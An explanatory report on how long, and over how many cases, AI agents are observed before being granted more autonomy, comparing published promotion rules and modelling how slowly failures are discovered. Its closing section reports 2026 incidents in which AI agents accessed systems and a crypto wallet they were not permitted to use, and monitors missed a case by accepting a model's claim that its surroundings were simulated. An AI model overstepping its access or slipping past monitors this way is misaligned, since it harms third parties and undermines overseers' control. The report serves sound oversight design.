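# Minimum observation periods before an AI system is given more autonomy, and how their length is chosen

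## Autonomy levels, promotion and the minimum period

An AI agent pairs a large language model with software tools, so it can look up an order, send an email or move money as well as write text. Organisations that use agents must decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work. Some supervise a new agent closely at first and loosen the supervision in steps. Some of these also require the agent to spend a fixed minimum time at each step before it can be considered for the next. This *minimum observation period* typically lasts weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a governance specification for agents, sets periods of two, four and eight weeks.

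### A refund agent

Take an online shop that wants an agent to handle refund requests. OpenAI, in *A practical guide to building agents*, gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions. The same guide puts large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The shop brings its agent in over four levels:

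1. The agent observes. It reads each request and records what it would have decided, while a clerk handles the refund as before.
2. The agent recommends. The clerk sees a proposed decision with reasons, and no money moves until the clerk approves.
3. The agent acts and notifies. It pays refunds up to a set amount by itself, and the clerk gets a message after each payment.
4. The agent acts alone. It settles everything within its limits and passes on only the requests that do not fit.

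The Cloud Security Alliance uses nearly the same ladder and lists refund processing "within limits" as a job for the third level. Its observing agents only report and flag. Observation is more informative in the *Agent Graduation Ladder*, from the documentation of the open-source project Agent Control Plane, where a new agent submits requests for action and the system grades them without carrying them out. The refund agent works this way at its first level, so the shop can compare its decisions with the clerk's.

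An *autonomy level* is a defined degree to which an AI system may act without a person's involvement. *Promotion* moves a system to a level with more autonomy, and *demotion* moves it back to one with less.

### What the levels describe

Other autonomy scales divide the levels differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and names its five levels after the role the user keeps. The last column of the table applies these roles to the shop, with the clerk as the user.

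| Level and role | What the user does | The clerk at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | Works through the queue and asks the agent to summarise an order history |
| L2 Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Keeps the disputed claims and leaves simple returns to the agent |
| L3 Consultant | Gives preferences and direction, but cannot take the controls | Tells the agent how lenient to be about damaged goods |
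| L4 Approver | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | Approves only refunds above a set amount |
| L5 Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Reads the list of payments |

The role names are easy to misread. A clerk who approves every refund is closer to the operator than to the approver, since an L1 agent may also suggest actions and then wait for permission. The shop's top level, where the agent still hands over an occasional request, resembles L4 more than L5, where the user can intervene only by switching the agent off. Knowing what level 3 means in one scheme therefore doesn't tell you what it means in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, attributes part of this variation to what the schemes grade, which is the agent's task performance in some and the agent's or user's role in others.

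Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally and which depends on the tools an agent can use. Giving the refund agent a tool for cancelling orders would therefore increase its agency, and letting it cancel orders without asking would increase its autonomy.

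*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates capability and permission on separate five-step scales and applies them to two systems deployed at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The paper rates it at the fourth level for capability but the third for permission, because unsupervised repairs can corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because actions on physical equipment are largely irreversible.

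Somebody has to decide when a system gets more autonomy, and the taxonomies give little help with that decision. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that ladders such as the one by Feng and colleagues assign tiers but don't specify how a system moves between them. The closest the Feng paper comes to a promotion rule is a proposed evaluation that starts the agent with no help and adds user involvement round by round until it passes a set of benchmark tasks. This gives a plausible level for the agent at the time of the test, but no rule for when an agent already at work should move up. Zheng and colleagues write that an organisation may advance a system as "operational confidence grows", but they give no criterion for how much growth is enough.

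People still promote agents out of habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its public interface for developers. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users gradually move from approving each step towards automatic approval, and the longest unsupervised sessions now last more than forty minutes. The same users interrupt more often when something looks wrong, so they are still watching. But no one could later check whether their habit of granting more autonomy had a basis.

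### Time, count and quality

A written rule can require elapsed time, a number of cases, or a standard of performance. The minimum observation period is the shortest calendar time a system must spend at a level before anyone may consider it for promotion. A *minimum case count* is the smallest number of tasks, actions or sessions it must complete there first. Both are ways of securing *exposure*, the amount of relevant operation that somebody has observed, measured in cases, hours or miles. The same period can produce very different case counts. Over twenty working days, a shop that gets 300 requests a day receives 6,000, while one that gets two a day receives 40.

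Quality conditions concern what happened in those cases. Many limit the *failure rate*, which is the probability of failure per case or the expected number of failures per unit of time. Others forbid any *critical incident*, a failure that the organisation defines as serious enough to block promotion. The refund shop might count a four-figure payment to a fraudster as critical, but not a refund that is two dollars short. A record without failures supports an *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence, usually 95%. It does not show that the failure rate is zero, since a low rate would often produce the same record.

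Published schemes combine these conditions in different ways. The pattern that Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* uses count and quality but sets no minimum time. A composite score must stay above a threshold throughout a rolling window of 50 actions. If every tool call is an action, and one refund takes four of them (find the order, check the payment, pay, write to the customer), the refund agent could qualify after about a dozen refunds, possibly on its first day. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, combines time and quality for agents that repair network faults at Microsoft. The agents must meet thresholds on five measures, including their success rate and how often humans override them, for a minimum evaluation period, whose length he does not give. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, sets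 only evidence requirements, and an agent gains a level for a class of task as soon as its scorecard meets them.

Weber and Taneja write their rule out as a formula. They divide an agent's output on one skill into consecutive windows *W* of *N* items each and define the correction rate ρ(*W*) as the share of items in a window that a person had to correct. Promotion after window *t* requires

ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃) and ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ,

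where τ is a ceiling the organisation sets. Where there is a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also pass it, and a person must authorise the move. Although this looks like a pure quality rule, it contains a minimum count, because the comparison needs four full windows, or 4*N* outputs. It also has an odd consequence. An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago cannot improve on zero, so the first inequality, read literally, holds a faultless agent where it is.

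### Necessary, never sufficient

A minimum period forbids promotion before a certain date and requires nothing after it. The Cloud Security Alliance states explicitly that completing the period only makes an agent eligible for promotion. The agent must still pass five gates, covering performance, security validation, business value, the incident record and sign-off by the responsible people.

Time is not enough by itself. A refund agent completes its four weeks even if it gets every third case wrong or sits idle for most of the month. A clean record also needs checking, because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading, as Weber and Taneja warn. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping by approvers among their open problems. A record can also look too good because of *discovery lag*, the time between a failure and someone noticing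 it. If the shop finds wrong payments only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month, the latest weeks of the record will look better than they were.

The main reason to make the period necessary is that early results can sway the people who decide on promotion. A run of easy requests can produce an excellent first fortnight, which will persuade a team that wants to cut costs. Fixing a minimum before anyone has seen a result rules out early promotion. This reasoning doesn't apply to demotion, and AWS, Malik, Weber and Taneja, and the Cloud Security Alliance all provide for automatic or immediate demotion when an agent's record turns bad. The asymmetry is reasonable for the shop too, because keeping the agent at the second level a month too long takes some of the clerk's time, while promoting it to the third a month too early can lose money that the shop can't recover.

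Using a minimum period also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout. AWS notes that an agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday after a change of prompt or model, and separate AWS operating guidance puts model changes in the same high-risk tier as increases in autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse when the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment changed, with a quicker renewal for minor updates. The equivalent for an observation period is a *clock reset*, which means restarting the period after the system or its surroundings change.

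### Observation in operation and tests before release

A test before release is much quicker. The shop could give its agent five hundred old requests with known right answers, deliberately including many difficult ones, and have a score the same afternoon. Rao, Keller and colleagues call such evaluations valuable in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, but note that they mostly take place in controlled environments. AWS starts every new agent at its lowest tier regardless of test performance.

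The requests an agent receives in operation differ from those in a test. Real customers write half a sentence, attach the wrong photograph and come back two months later with a second complaint about the same order. The agent also pays out real money, and its decisions can change the requests it later receives, because a customer who discovers which story gets a refund may tell others. Unlike in a test, where the builder chooses the share of hard cases, nobody knows in advance how many of next month's requests will be *edge cases*, rare situations that the system's usual behaviour may not handle. OpenAI recommends human intervention early in deployment partly because it helps to uncover edge cases.

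Tests are scored against answers that somebody has already marked, but in live operation a refund counts as correct until someone finds out otherwise. One remedy is to combine testing with live operation. AWS inserts synthetic cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of live traffic, and Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks on whether reviewers are still paying attention. The refund agent's first level also combines features of both, since the agent sees real requests in their real proportions but its decisions have no consequences because only the clerk's decision counts.

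So the shop benefits from watching its agent at work, and a fixed minimum is one way to make sure that it does. Whether the minimum should be a length of time depends on what waiting adds that more cases would not. How much observation is enough depends on the failure rate the shop can accept and on how often awkward requests arrive. The shop also has to ask whether the agent's record at the second level, where a clerk checked payments before they were made, still applies at the third, where the clerk learns of a payment only afterwards.

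## Minimum periods and case counts in published frameworks

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's periods of two, four and eight weeks, the refund agent would need at least fourteen weeks to move from observing to acting alone. Most other published frameworks count sessions, outputs or single actions, and a busy agent could meet some of their minimums in a day. These frameworks usually give a reason for having a minimum, but rarely for the specific number.

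### Periods in weeks and months

Under the Alliance's framework, an agent must pass the same five gates for each of its three promotions, and the requirements increase with the level. The performance gate includes the time requirement, along with those for accuracy and availability.

| | To level 2 (recommends) | To level 3 (acts, then notifies) | To level 4 (acts alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum period at the level below | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
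| Accuracy | Not applicable | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline, stakeholder sign-off | Also a calculation of the return | As for level 3 |
| Incidents | No critical incident | Also root causes analysed and fixes verified | As for level 3 |
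| Approval | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

The accuracy requirement is stricter for shops with fewer refunds. Over eight weeks, or forty working days, a shop with 300 refunds a day handles 12,000, and its agent can get 119 of them wrong and still be above 99%. A shop with two a day handles only 80, so a single mistake leaves its agent at 98.75%. That agent needs either a perfect record or a longer observation period. A minimum case count would at least have made this problem clear to the small shop, but the Alliance's gates don't include one.

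The Alliance announced its minimum periods without explaining them, but the announcement includes a timetable for building the controls that agents need at each stage, such as logging, anomaly detection and a kill switch. The three phases take two to three weeks, four to six weeks, and eight to twelve weeks, and the lower ends match the minimum periods. A team could therefore build the controls for the next level while an agent works at the current one. The Alliance doesn't make this connection, and the periods of two, four and eight weeks could also come from simple doubling. If the connection is real, the periods reflect how long engineers need to build the controls and have little to do with how much evidence the agent's record should contain.

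The announcement comes with an example from a healthcare IT team that the Alliance doesn't name. The team's agent spent two weeks summarising data and flagging problems, then four weeks proposing fixes that people had to approve. They approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The example shows that a team can follow this timetable. But the Alliance doesn't say how many proposals there were, and its account ends before the agent acts on its own, so it's unclear whether two or eight weeks at the second level would have led to a different decision.

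The rules for what happens after a failure are harder to establish. The Alliance's announcement provides for automatic demotion from the top level after any significant incident. RuleMesh, a company that supplies regulatory data to agents, gives more detail in its article *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026). It writes that a critical incident at any level sends the agent back to the lowest one, three minor incidents in an evaluation period move it down one level, and a change of the underlying model resets the evaluation. An agent that gets a new model every three months would then never finish the fourteen-week progression. These details are second-hand, and RuleMesh at one point assigns the eight clean weeks to the third level, whereas the Alliance requires them for the fourth.

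Some organisations use the framework's level names without its time requirement. In its *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), Microsoft claims the third level for its own Agent Governance Toolkit based on 25 technical requirements and does not mention time served. That is defensible because the toolkit is software for controlling agents and has no work record of its own, but a buyer could take the label to mean that an agent had completed the required six weeks. Microsoft also lists as a gap that the toolkit keeps its baselines of normal agent behaviour only in memory and does not store them between sessions, which would make an eight-week record harder to judge.

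Some less authoritative sources set longer periods. In *Trust score architecture*, the practitioner poojithamarreddy asks for a trust score above 85% over 60 days before a team widens a coding agent's scope. Trustmybot's self-published standard for agents that make commitments on behalf of companies reserves its top tier for agents that have held a score of 0.95 for at least 180 days.

### Counting actions, sessions and outputs

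AWS uses the smallest unit, a single action, and requires an agent to maintain its score over fifty of them. The score runs from 0 to 100, with accuracy weighted at 25%, efficiency at 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each. The upper three of the four tiers begin at 41, 71 and 91 points. An agent needs five more points than that to enter a tier (46, 76 or 96), but stays in it until its score drops back to the bottom of the tier's range. An agent with 73 points therefore stays in the second tier if it is already there, or in the third if it has already reached that tier. The margin prevents an agent near a boundary from changing tier every few actions.

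An agent may need more than fifty actions, or about a dozen refunds, because AWS also computes each score over the latest fifty actions. If the agent gets no score until its fiftieth action, it needs 99 actions to produce fifty scores in a row. At four actions per refund, that is about 25 refunds, which the busy shop receives in a morning.

AWS caps an agent's safety score according to how often operators reject its proposals, so a 30% rejection rate caps the score at 70. Because safety makes up only a fifth of the total score, an agent with full marks elsewhere could have one in five proposals rejected and still reach the 96 points required for full autonomy. A separate safety floor may prevent this, but AWS gives no figure for it.

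Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, counts sessions, which are bounded runs of work on one item, such as a travel booking. The document is an Internet-Draft (version 03, September 2026) that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors update them, and nobody has adopted this one as a standard.

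Sato scores an agent from 0 to 1 on five properties: whether its stated confidence matches what the policy engine permits, whether it asks for human help at the right moments, whether it reaches its goals, how seldom it has to undo its own steps, and whether it adapts after a refusal. The system recommends a promotion when

- all five scores reach thresholds that the operator sets,
- each score has at least 20 sessions behind it,
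- no score is declining, and
- no strongly negative event has occurred in the last 30 days.

A person must then approve, and operators cannot switch this requirement off.

In Sato's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, a booking agent has a combined score of 0.79 after ten sessions and gets no recommendation because ten are too few. After thirty sessions, it has reached its goal in 26, its combined score is 0.87, and a person approves its promotion. But the number of sessions is a poor guide to a skill that most sessions don't test. The agent asked for help only three or four times in the thirty sessions, so its score of 0.88 for asking at the right moments depends on those few occasions, although Sato treats the score as based on more than 20 sessions.

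*ATEP* (Stone, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, sets a weaker rule for agents that work across online marketplaces. Its default thresholds are 10, 50 and 200 sessions. An agent that operates a web browser may click and type after 10 sessions, log in to websites after 50 if it also has a cryptographic key that identifies it, and make payments after 200 if it also passes a manual review by the platform. Failed sessions count towards all three thresholds. An agent's success rate appears on its public record and earns it badges but does not affect promotion. An agent with a key could therefore log in to websites after failing all of its first 50 sessions, and if it kept failing, only the manual review would prevent it from making payments after 200.

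Weber and Taneja, whose rule compares correction rates across windows of *N* outputs, leave the value of *N* open. Suppose the shop picks 50 and sets the ceiling at 5%. The agent's first five windows might look like this:

| Window | Corrections out of 50 | Correction rate | Rate three windows earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18% | – | No comparison possible |
| 2 | 6 | 12% | – | No comparison possible |
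| 3 | 7 | 14% | – | No comparison possible |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | 18% | Better, but above the ceiling |
| 5 | 2 | 4% | 12% | Meets both conditions |

After 250 recommendations, the agent meets both conditions on corrections and then needs only to pass the automatic scorer, if there is one, and be authorised by a person. The busy shop reaches that number in less than a day and the quiet one in 125 working days. An agent's first step, from only observing to writing drafts, needs only a person's authorisation after a number of observed sessions, which Weber and Taneja also leave unspecified.

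Nobody has yet shown how well this rule selects agents. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition to measure output quality and to test a change of technique when the requests changed, but it did not promote any agents.

### Requiring improvement, or only no decline

Weber and Taneja require the correction rate to fall, while Sato requires only that no score is declining, by default over the last ten sessions. The two conditions have much the same effect for an agent that starts badly and learns. But an agent that is already good can meet Sato's condition and fail Weber and Taneja's, because its correction rate may have little room to fall.

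An agent whose true correction rate stays at 4% will still vary by chance, with one correction in one window and three in another. With windows of 50 and a 5% ceiling, a binomial calculation gives it about a 36% chance at any one check of meeting both conditions, a rate under the ceiling and lower than the rate three windows earlier. Its chance of meeting both at least once in three checks is about 74%, so it will usually become eligible soon without having improved. Weber and Taneja chose the gap of three windows to allow for normal variance while detecting genuine improvement, but at this window size the comparison does little to distinguish improvement from variance. Larger windows reduce the noise, but a shop with few cases has to wait longer to fill them.

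Sato's condition does not hold back a good agent for failing to improve. However, Sato gives no formula for when a score counts as declining, and one or two bad sessions out of ten could look like a trend.

### Thirty days that are not a waiting period

Sato's rule requires that an agent have had no strongly negative event in the last 30 days, which delays only agents that have had one. A new agent that completes 20 sessions on its first day without such an event can get its recommendation that evening, so the 30 days are not a minimum observation period.

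Sato's broad list of these events includes a session that ended in a policy violation, a withdrawn mandate, and an urgent request for help that no human answered in time. It also includes any action that the agent proposed with a stated confidence of 0.80 or more and the policy engine refused without sending it to a human. Such refusals can be minor, and a busy agent will have more of them. If they happen once in a thousand actions, an agent that takes ten actions a day goes about 100 days between them, while an equally reliable agent that takes a thousand a day has about one a day and hardly ever goes 30 days without one.

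The Cloud Security Alliance's criterion of eight weeks without a critical incident is also harder for a busier agent to meet, because the agent has more opportunities to fail in that time. The effect is smaller here because the organisation can define critical incidents narrowly.

### Requiring both time and cases

A rule can also set both a minimum observation period and a minimum case count. In an example from a post on earned autonomy on the engineering blog tianpan.co, the agent must keep its error rate on write operations below 0.5% and the rate of human overrides below 3%, with no large departures from its usual behaviour, over 500 operations or 30 days, "whichever comes later". The busy shop reaches 500 refunds on its second day but must still complete the 30 days. The quiet shop has only a few dozen refunds after 30 days and needs 250 working days to reach 500. The two requirements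 take equally long at about 17 operations a day.

The same post dismisses promotion after 20 successful operations as a decision based on noise and recommends at least a few hundred operations for anything consequential. Sato's 20 sessions probably fall short of that, because the booking agent in Sato's example made 47 booking changes in its first ten sessions and at that rate would make about a hundred in 20.

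AgentLair (2026), a vendor of trust scores for agents, gets a similar effect from a single number. Its software counts at most 15 observations for each day an agent is active, so 10,000 events in one session count as 15. If a rule required 500 observations under this cap, the busy shop would need 34 days and the quiet one 250. For steady traffic, this is the same as requiring both 500 cases and 34 days. AgentLair introduced the cap because a plain count rewards bursts of activity, which an agent's owner could produce on purpose.

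Leaving out the words "whichever comes later" can make a minimum ambiguous. RuleMesh reports that the Alliance's framework requires a baseline of an agent's normal behaviour from at least "7 days or 1,000 operations", and doesn't specify whether the earlier or the later applies. This baseline is used to detect anomalies and is not itself a condition for promotion, but a promotion rule with the same wording would be just as ambiguous. The quiet shop would have its baseline after a week, from at most 14 refunds, if the earlier applies, but only after 500 working days if the later does.

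### Who approves, and who can demote

Sato and Weber and Taneja both require a human decision for every promotion. The Cloud Security Alliance also names the roles that must approve it, and adds the risk committee for the top level. AWS names no approver. Its system removes the policy that blocked the agent's tools once the score qualifies. The fifty actions therefore matter more than a similar number would elsewhere, because no person has to review the record first.

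Sato's draft, oddly, lets operators automate a reduction of authority only if the system classes it as advisory, the mildest of three degrees of urgency. More urgent reductions always need a person's approval. An agent that has just violated a policy therefore keeps its level until someone responds, while one that has performed slightly below expectations can be demoted automatically. AWS demotes an agent immediately if safety falls below the minimum or the system detects an injection attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads.

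Under Stone's draft, an agent keeps its tier even if later sessions fail, and only an administrator can demote it. Stone says the rule is meant to prevent gaming through selective deletion of sessions, but the draft already forbids deleting them.

### The rules compared

| Framework | Unit and number | Added conditions | Who approves | Stated reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 2, 4 and 8 weeks | Accuracy, availability, security tests, business value, no critical incident | Technical and business owners, later also the security team and risk committee | None in the announcement |
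| AWS | 50 actions | Score five points above the tier's floor throughout | Nobody named | None for the 50; the margin prevents oscillation |
| Sato | 20 sessions | Five score thresholds, no decline, 30 days without a strongly negative event | A human, always | Confidence is low below 20; no reason for 20 itself |
| Weber and Taneja | At least four windows of *N* outputs, *N* left open | Fewer corrections than three windows earlier, a ceiling, a scorer where validated | A human, always | The gap of three windows allows for normal variance |
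| Stone | 10, 50 and 200 sessions | A cryptographic key from 50 | A platform reviewer, at 200 only | None; Stone calls them reference defaults |
| tianpan.co | 500 operations or 30 days, whichever is later | Limits on errors, overrides and unusual behaviour | Someone whose name the team records | Small samples are noise |

The last column contains little, even where the author explains other parameters carefully. Sato gives a reason for each of the five weights in the combined score and for each of the five rates at which an old score fades, but none for the 20 sessions and 30 days. None of these authors derives a number from a failure rate that the organisation could accept, although a minimum case count follows quite directly from such a rate. Several treat their figures as provisional. Stone lets platforms change the thresholds if they document the new values, and AWS offers its tier boundaries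 as a starting template. An organisation that copies one of these numbers still has to work out whether it suits its own traffic and losses.

Government guidance may not specify minimum periods or case counts either. Weber and Taneja cite the 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, as an example of a governance framework that remains high-level.

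Data on how people use Claude Code offer a rough comparison. Anthropic found that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Citing Anthropic's data, tianpan.co reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval about 20% of the time, and that the share rises above 40% only by their 750th session. Sato's minimum is 20 sessions and Stone's is 200, both far fewer than 750. But the 750 sessions measure a user's experience, and the model may have changed more than once during them, so they can't replace a record of one system's performance.

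*Shadow to Autopilot* (tianpan.co, 2026) rejects a fixed number and says that a trial in shadow mode, like the refund agent's first level, should end when the team has seen enough variety. The team divides incoming requests into meaningful groups and checks whether the system's behaviour stays within acceptable bounds for each group. High-volume requests may need only days, and rare transaction types may need weeks. The refund shop could see plenty of ordinary returns within days and still be waiting in the second month for its first disputed claim on a gift bought with a voucher.

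## What calendar time adds to a count of cases

Under a rule that requires both 500 cases and 30 days, the busy shop reaches 500 cases almost at once and then waits another four weeks, while the clerk keeps approving refunds that the agent could perhaps settle by itself. That delay is worthwhile only if the extra weeks can do something that the first 500 cases could not.

### Conditions that follow the calendar

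Five hundred requests handled on a Monday and a Tuesday are poor evidence of how an agent will perform on the last day of the month. If the payment system rejects some entries while the finance team closes the accounts, the agent won't encounter that problem until then, even if it handles 5,000 requests on that Monday and Tuesday. A waiting period helps only if it includes a date when the problem can occur, which depends on the period's length and often on the day it starts. The percentages below are the share of start dates in a 365-day year for which the period includes the condition.

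| Condition | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends | Must contain two | Must contain four | Must contain eight |
| Last day of a month | May (46%) | May (92%) | Must contain one, may contain two (84%) |
| Last day of a quarter | May (15%) | May (31%) | May (61%) |
| A date that comes once a year | May (4%) | May (8%) | May (15%) |
| The whole of a four-week season | Cannot | May, from a single start date | May (8%) |
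| A whole quarter | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

A four-week observation period includes a month-end for 92% of possible start dates. However, a period that starts on the first of the month, the most natural choice, misses the month-end in any month longer than 28 days. For example, a period that starts on 1 July ends on 28 July, three days too early. Starting on the 8th would avoid this. Closing the accounts also takes time after the last day of the month. If it takes the whole following week, and the period must include both the month-end and that week, only 69% of start dates are suitable.

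Suppose the shop follows the Cloud Security Alliance's periods and starts its agent on 1 September. The agent observes until 14 September and recommends until 12 October, so the quarter ends while the clerk still approves every refund. It then pays refunds by itself until 7 December, a period that includes two month-ends but no quarter-end. On 8 December it becomes eligible for the top level, before people return their Christmas presents in January. Fourteen weeks always include a quarter-end, since no quarter is longer than 92 days, but it may fall while the agent is at a level where a person catches its mistakes.

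The right period also depends on the job. The Cloud Security Alliance lists processing refunds, reordering inventory and distributing scheduled reports as work for its third level, and requires the same eight-week period at that level for all of them. An agent that sends quarterly reports on the last day of the quarter would have nothing to send during 39% of possible eight-week periods. An agent that reorders stock could spend all eight weeks in a season when demand hardly changes.

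Weekends are the only condition that even the shortest period must include, and they matter mostly because people are away. At the third level, the agent can pay refunds on a Saturday, but the clerk doesn't see its notifications until Monday. A repeated mistake can therefore continue for two days longer than it would midweek. A trial run only during office hours would not test for this, even if it counts as four full weeks under the rule.

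Even a long period gives few examples of a condition tied to the calendar. In eight weeks, even the busy shop sees at most two month-ends. If closing the accounts goes wrong one time in four, the agent has a 56% chance of getting through both without trouble. Where one date matters a lot, the rule can forbid promotion until the agent has worked through it, say a quarterly closing. This works better than lengthening the period and hoping it includes the date.

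### Failures that nobody has found yet

A longer period also gives people more time to find failures that have already happened. How much this helps depends on the discovery lag, the time between a failure and its discovery, and the effect can be roughly estimated with a simple model.

Suppose that failures occur evenly over a period of length *T*, and that the lag follows an exponential distribution with mean *L*. Under that distribution, an undiscovered failure has the same chance of coming to light each day, however long it has gone unnoticed. A failure at time *t* leaves *T* − *t* until the end of the period, so the chance that somebody finds it by then is 1 − e^(−(*T*−*t*)/*L*). The average of this over all times from 0 to *T* is the share of failures known at the end:

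(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−(*T*−*t*)/*L*)) d*t* = 1 − (*L*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*L*)).

The share of failures that surface during the observation period depends only on the ratio of the period's length, *T*, to the mean lag, *L*. Roughly *T*/(2*L*) of the failures surface if the period is much shorter than the mean lag, and all but roughly *L*/*T* of them surface if it is much longer.

| Mean discovery lag | Known after 2 weeks | Known after 4 weeks | Known after 8 weeks |
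|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| 1 week | 57% | 75% | 88% |
| 6 weeks | 15% | 27% | 45% |
| 12 weeks | 8% | 15% | 27% |

If failures are discovered after a mean lag of six weeks, more than half of them are still unknown at the end of eight weeks, the longest period that the Cloud Security Alliance requires. Its condition of "zero critical incidents" can therefore only mean zero discovered incidents. Suppose an agent causes a critical incident at random about once every four weeks, which is far too often. It has a 14% chance of causing none in eight weeks, but a 41% chance that none will have been discovered by then. About two thirds of such agents with no discovered incidents would therefore have caused at least one.

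The model can overstate how quickly failures surface. If every failure took exactly six weeks to surface, none would be known after two or four weeks, and only a quarter would be known after eight. Some failures never surface. Others surface together at a scheduled check, such as the month-end reconciliation. If that is the shop's only check, an agent that starts on 1 July will finish its four weeks on 28 July with no recorded failures, however many there were.

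The lag also varies with the kind of mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will complain within days, but if it refunds twice the right amount, the customer may never mention it. The early record therefore contains mostly mistakes that hurt customers, and the ones that cost the shop money show up later. A team that sees a few complaints and no losses after a month could easily conclude that the agent is too strict.

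Shortening the lag is usually better than waiting longer. If the shop cuts the mean lag from six weeks to one, the share of failures known after eight weeks rises from 45% to 88%. With the six-week lag, the shop would have to wait 48 weeks to reach the same share. Spot checks help less. If the clerk rechecks a random tenth of the payments the next day, the other nine tenths keep their old lag, and the share of all failures known after eight weeks rises only to about 50%. The shop can still use the sample to estimate the agent's failure rate with little delay, but not to establish that no critical incident has occurred.

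### Lags in two cases from 2026

In 2026, two AI developers each took more than six weeks to find some serious failures. Both cases involved models in internal training or safety tests, without the full safeguards of released products, so neither model was serving an observation period. The cases still show how long a failure can stay hidden.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent gained access early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10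 September, and the prime minister made the incident public on 23 September, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

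| Stage | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, earliest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| From the incident to its discovery | At most 55 days | 85 to 114 days |
| From discovery to notifying those affected | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| From notification to publication | 13 days | 3 days |

An eight-week observation period that began on the day of the Medicare access would have ended on 12 August, and OpenAI found the incident by that date at the latest. If the access had happened in the second week of the period and OpenAI had taken eight weeks to find it, the period would have ended with no incident on record. In Anthropic's case, an eight-week period that began on the day of the earliest incident would have ended at least four weeks before anyone noticed.

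Both developers found these failures only when they reviewed older records, after learning in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The exponential model, in which the chance of discovery is the same every day, fits this badly because the failures stayed hidden until somebody had a reason to look. Without the July incident, they might have stayed hidden much longer. Complaints from the affected organisations didn't reveal them either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Australia's prime minister said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

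A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but overlooked a set of transcripts that belonged in it. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports that in August it found a fourth incident among them, which had happened in January, at least 26 weeks earlier. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. When it tested some of its newer monitors on the known incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed one of the three main cases, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Checking more often with a given monitor doesn't shorten the delay in finding failures that the monitor can't recognise.

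OpenAI's other incidents followed a similar pattern. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) counts 19 cases on the company's incident page by October. Most happened in May or June and were identified or published months later. In one, an agent made a purchase on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI identified this in September, more than nine weeks later. In another, an AI model that graded the agent's answers did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. A promotion rule based on graded answers would have the same weakness.

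The average of these lags can't be used in the formula. A lag is known only after someone finds the failure, so the average leaves out the failures that take longest to find.

### Who has to know, and how seriously

An incident's discovery date is easy to confuse with its disclosure date. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a batch of announcements from 16 September. Most of the cases on OpenAI's page are from the spring and early summer, but anyone who dated them by announcement would think its agents had behaved unusually badly in September.

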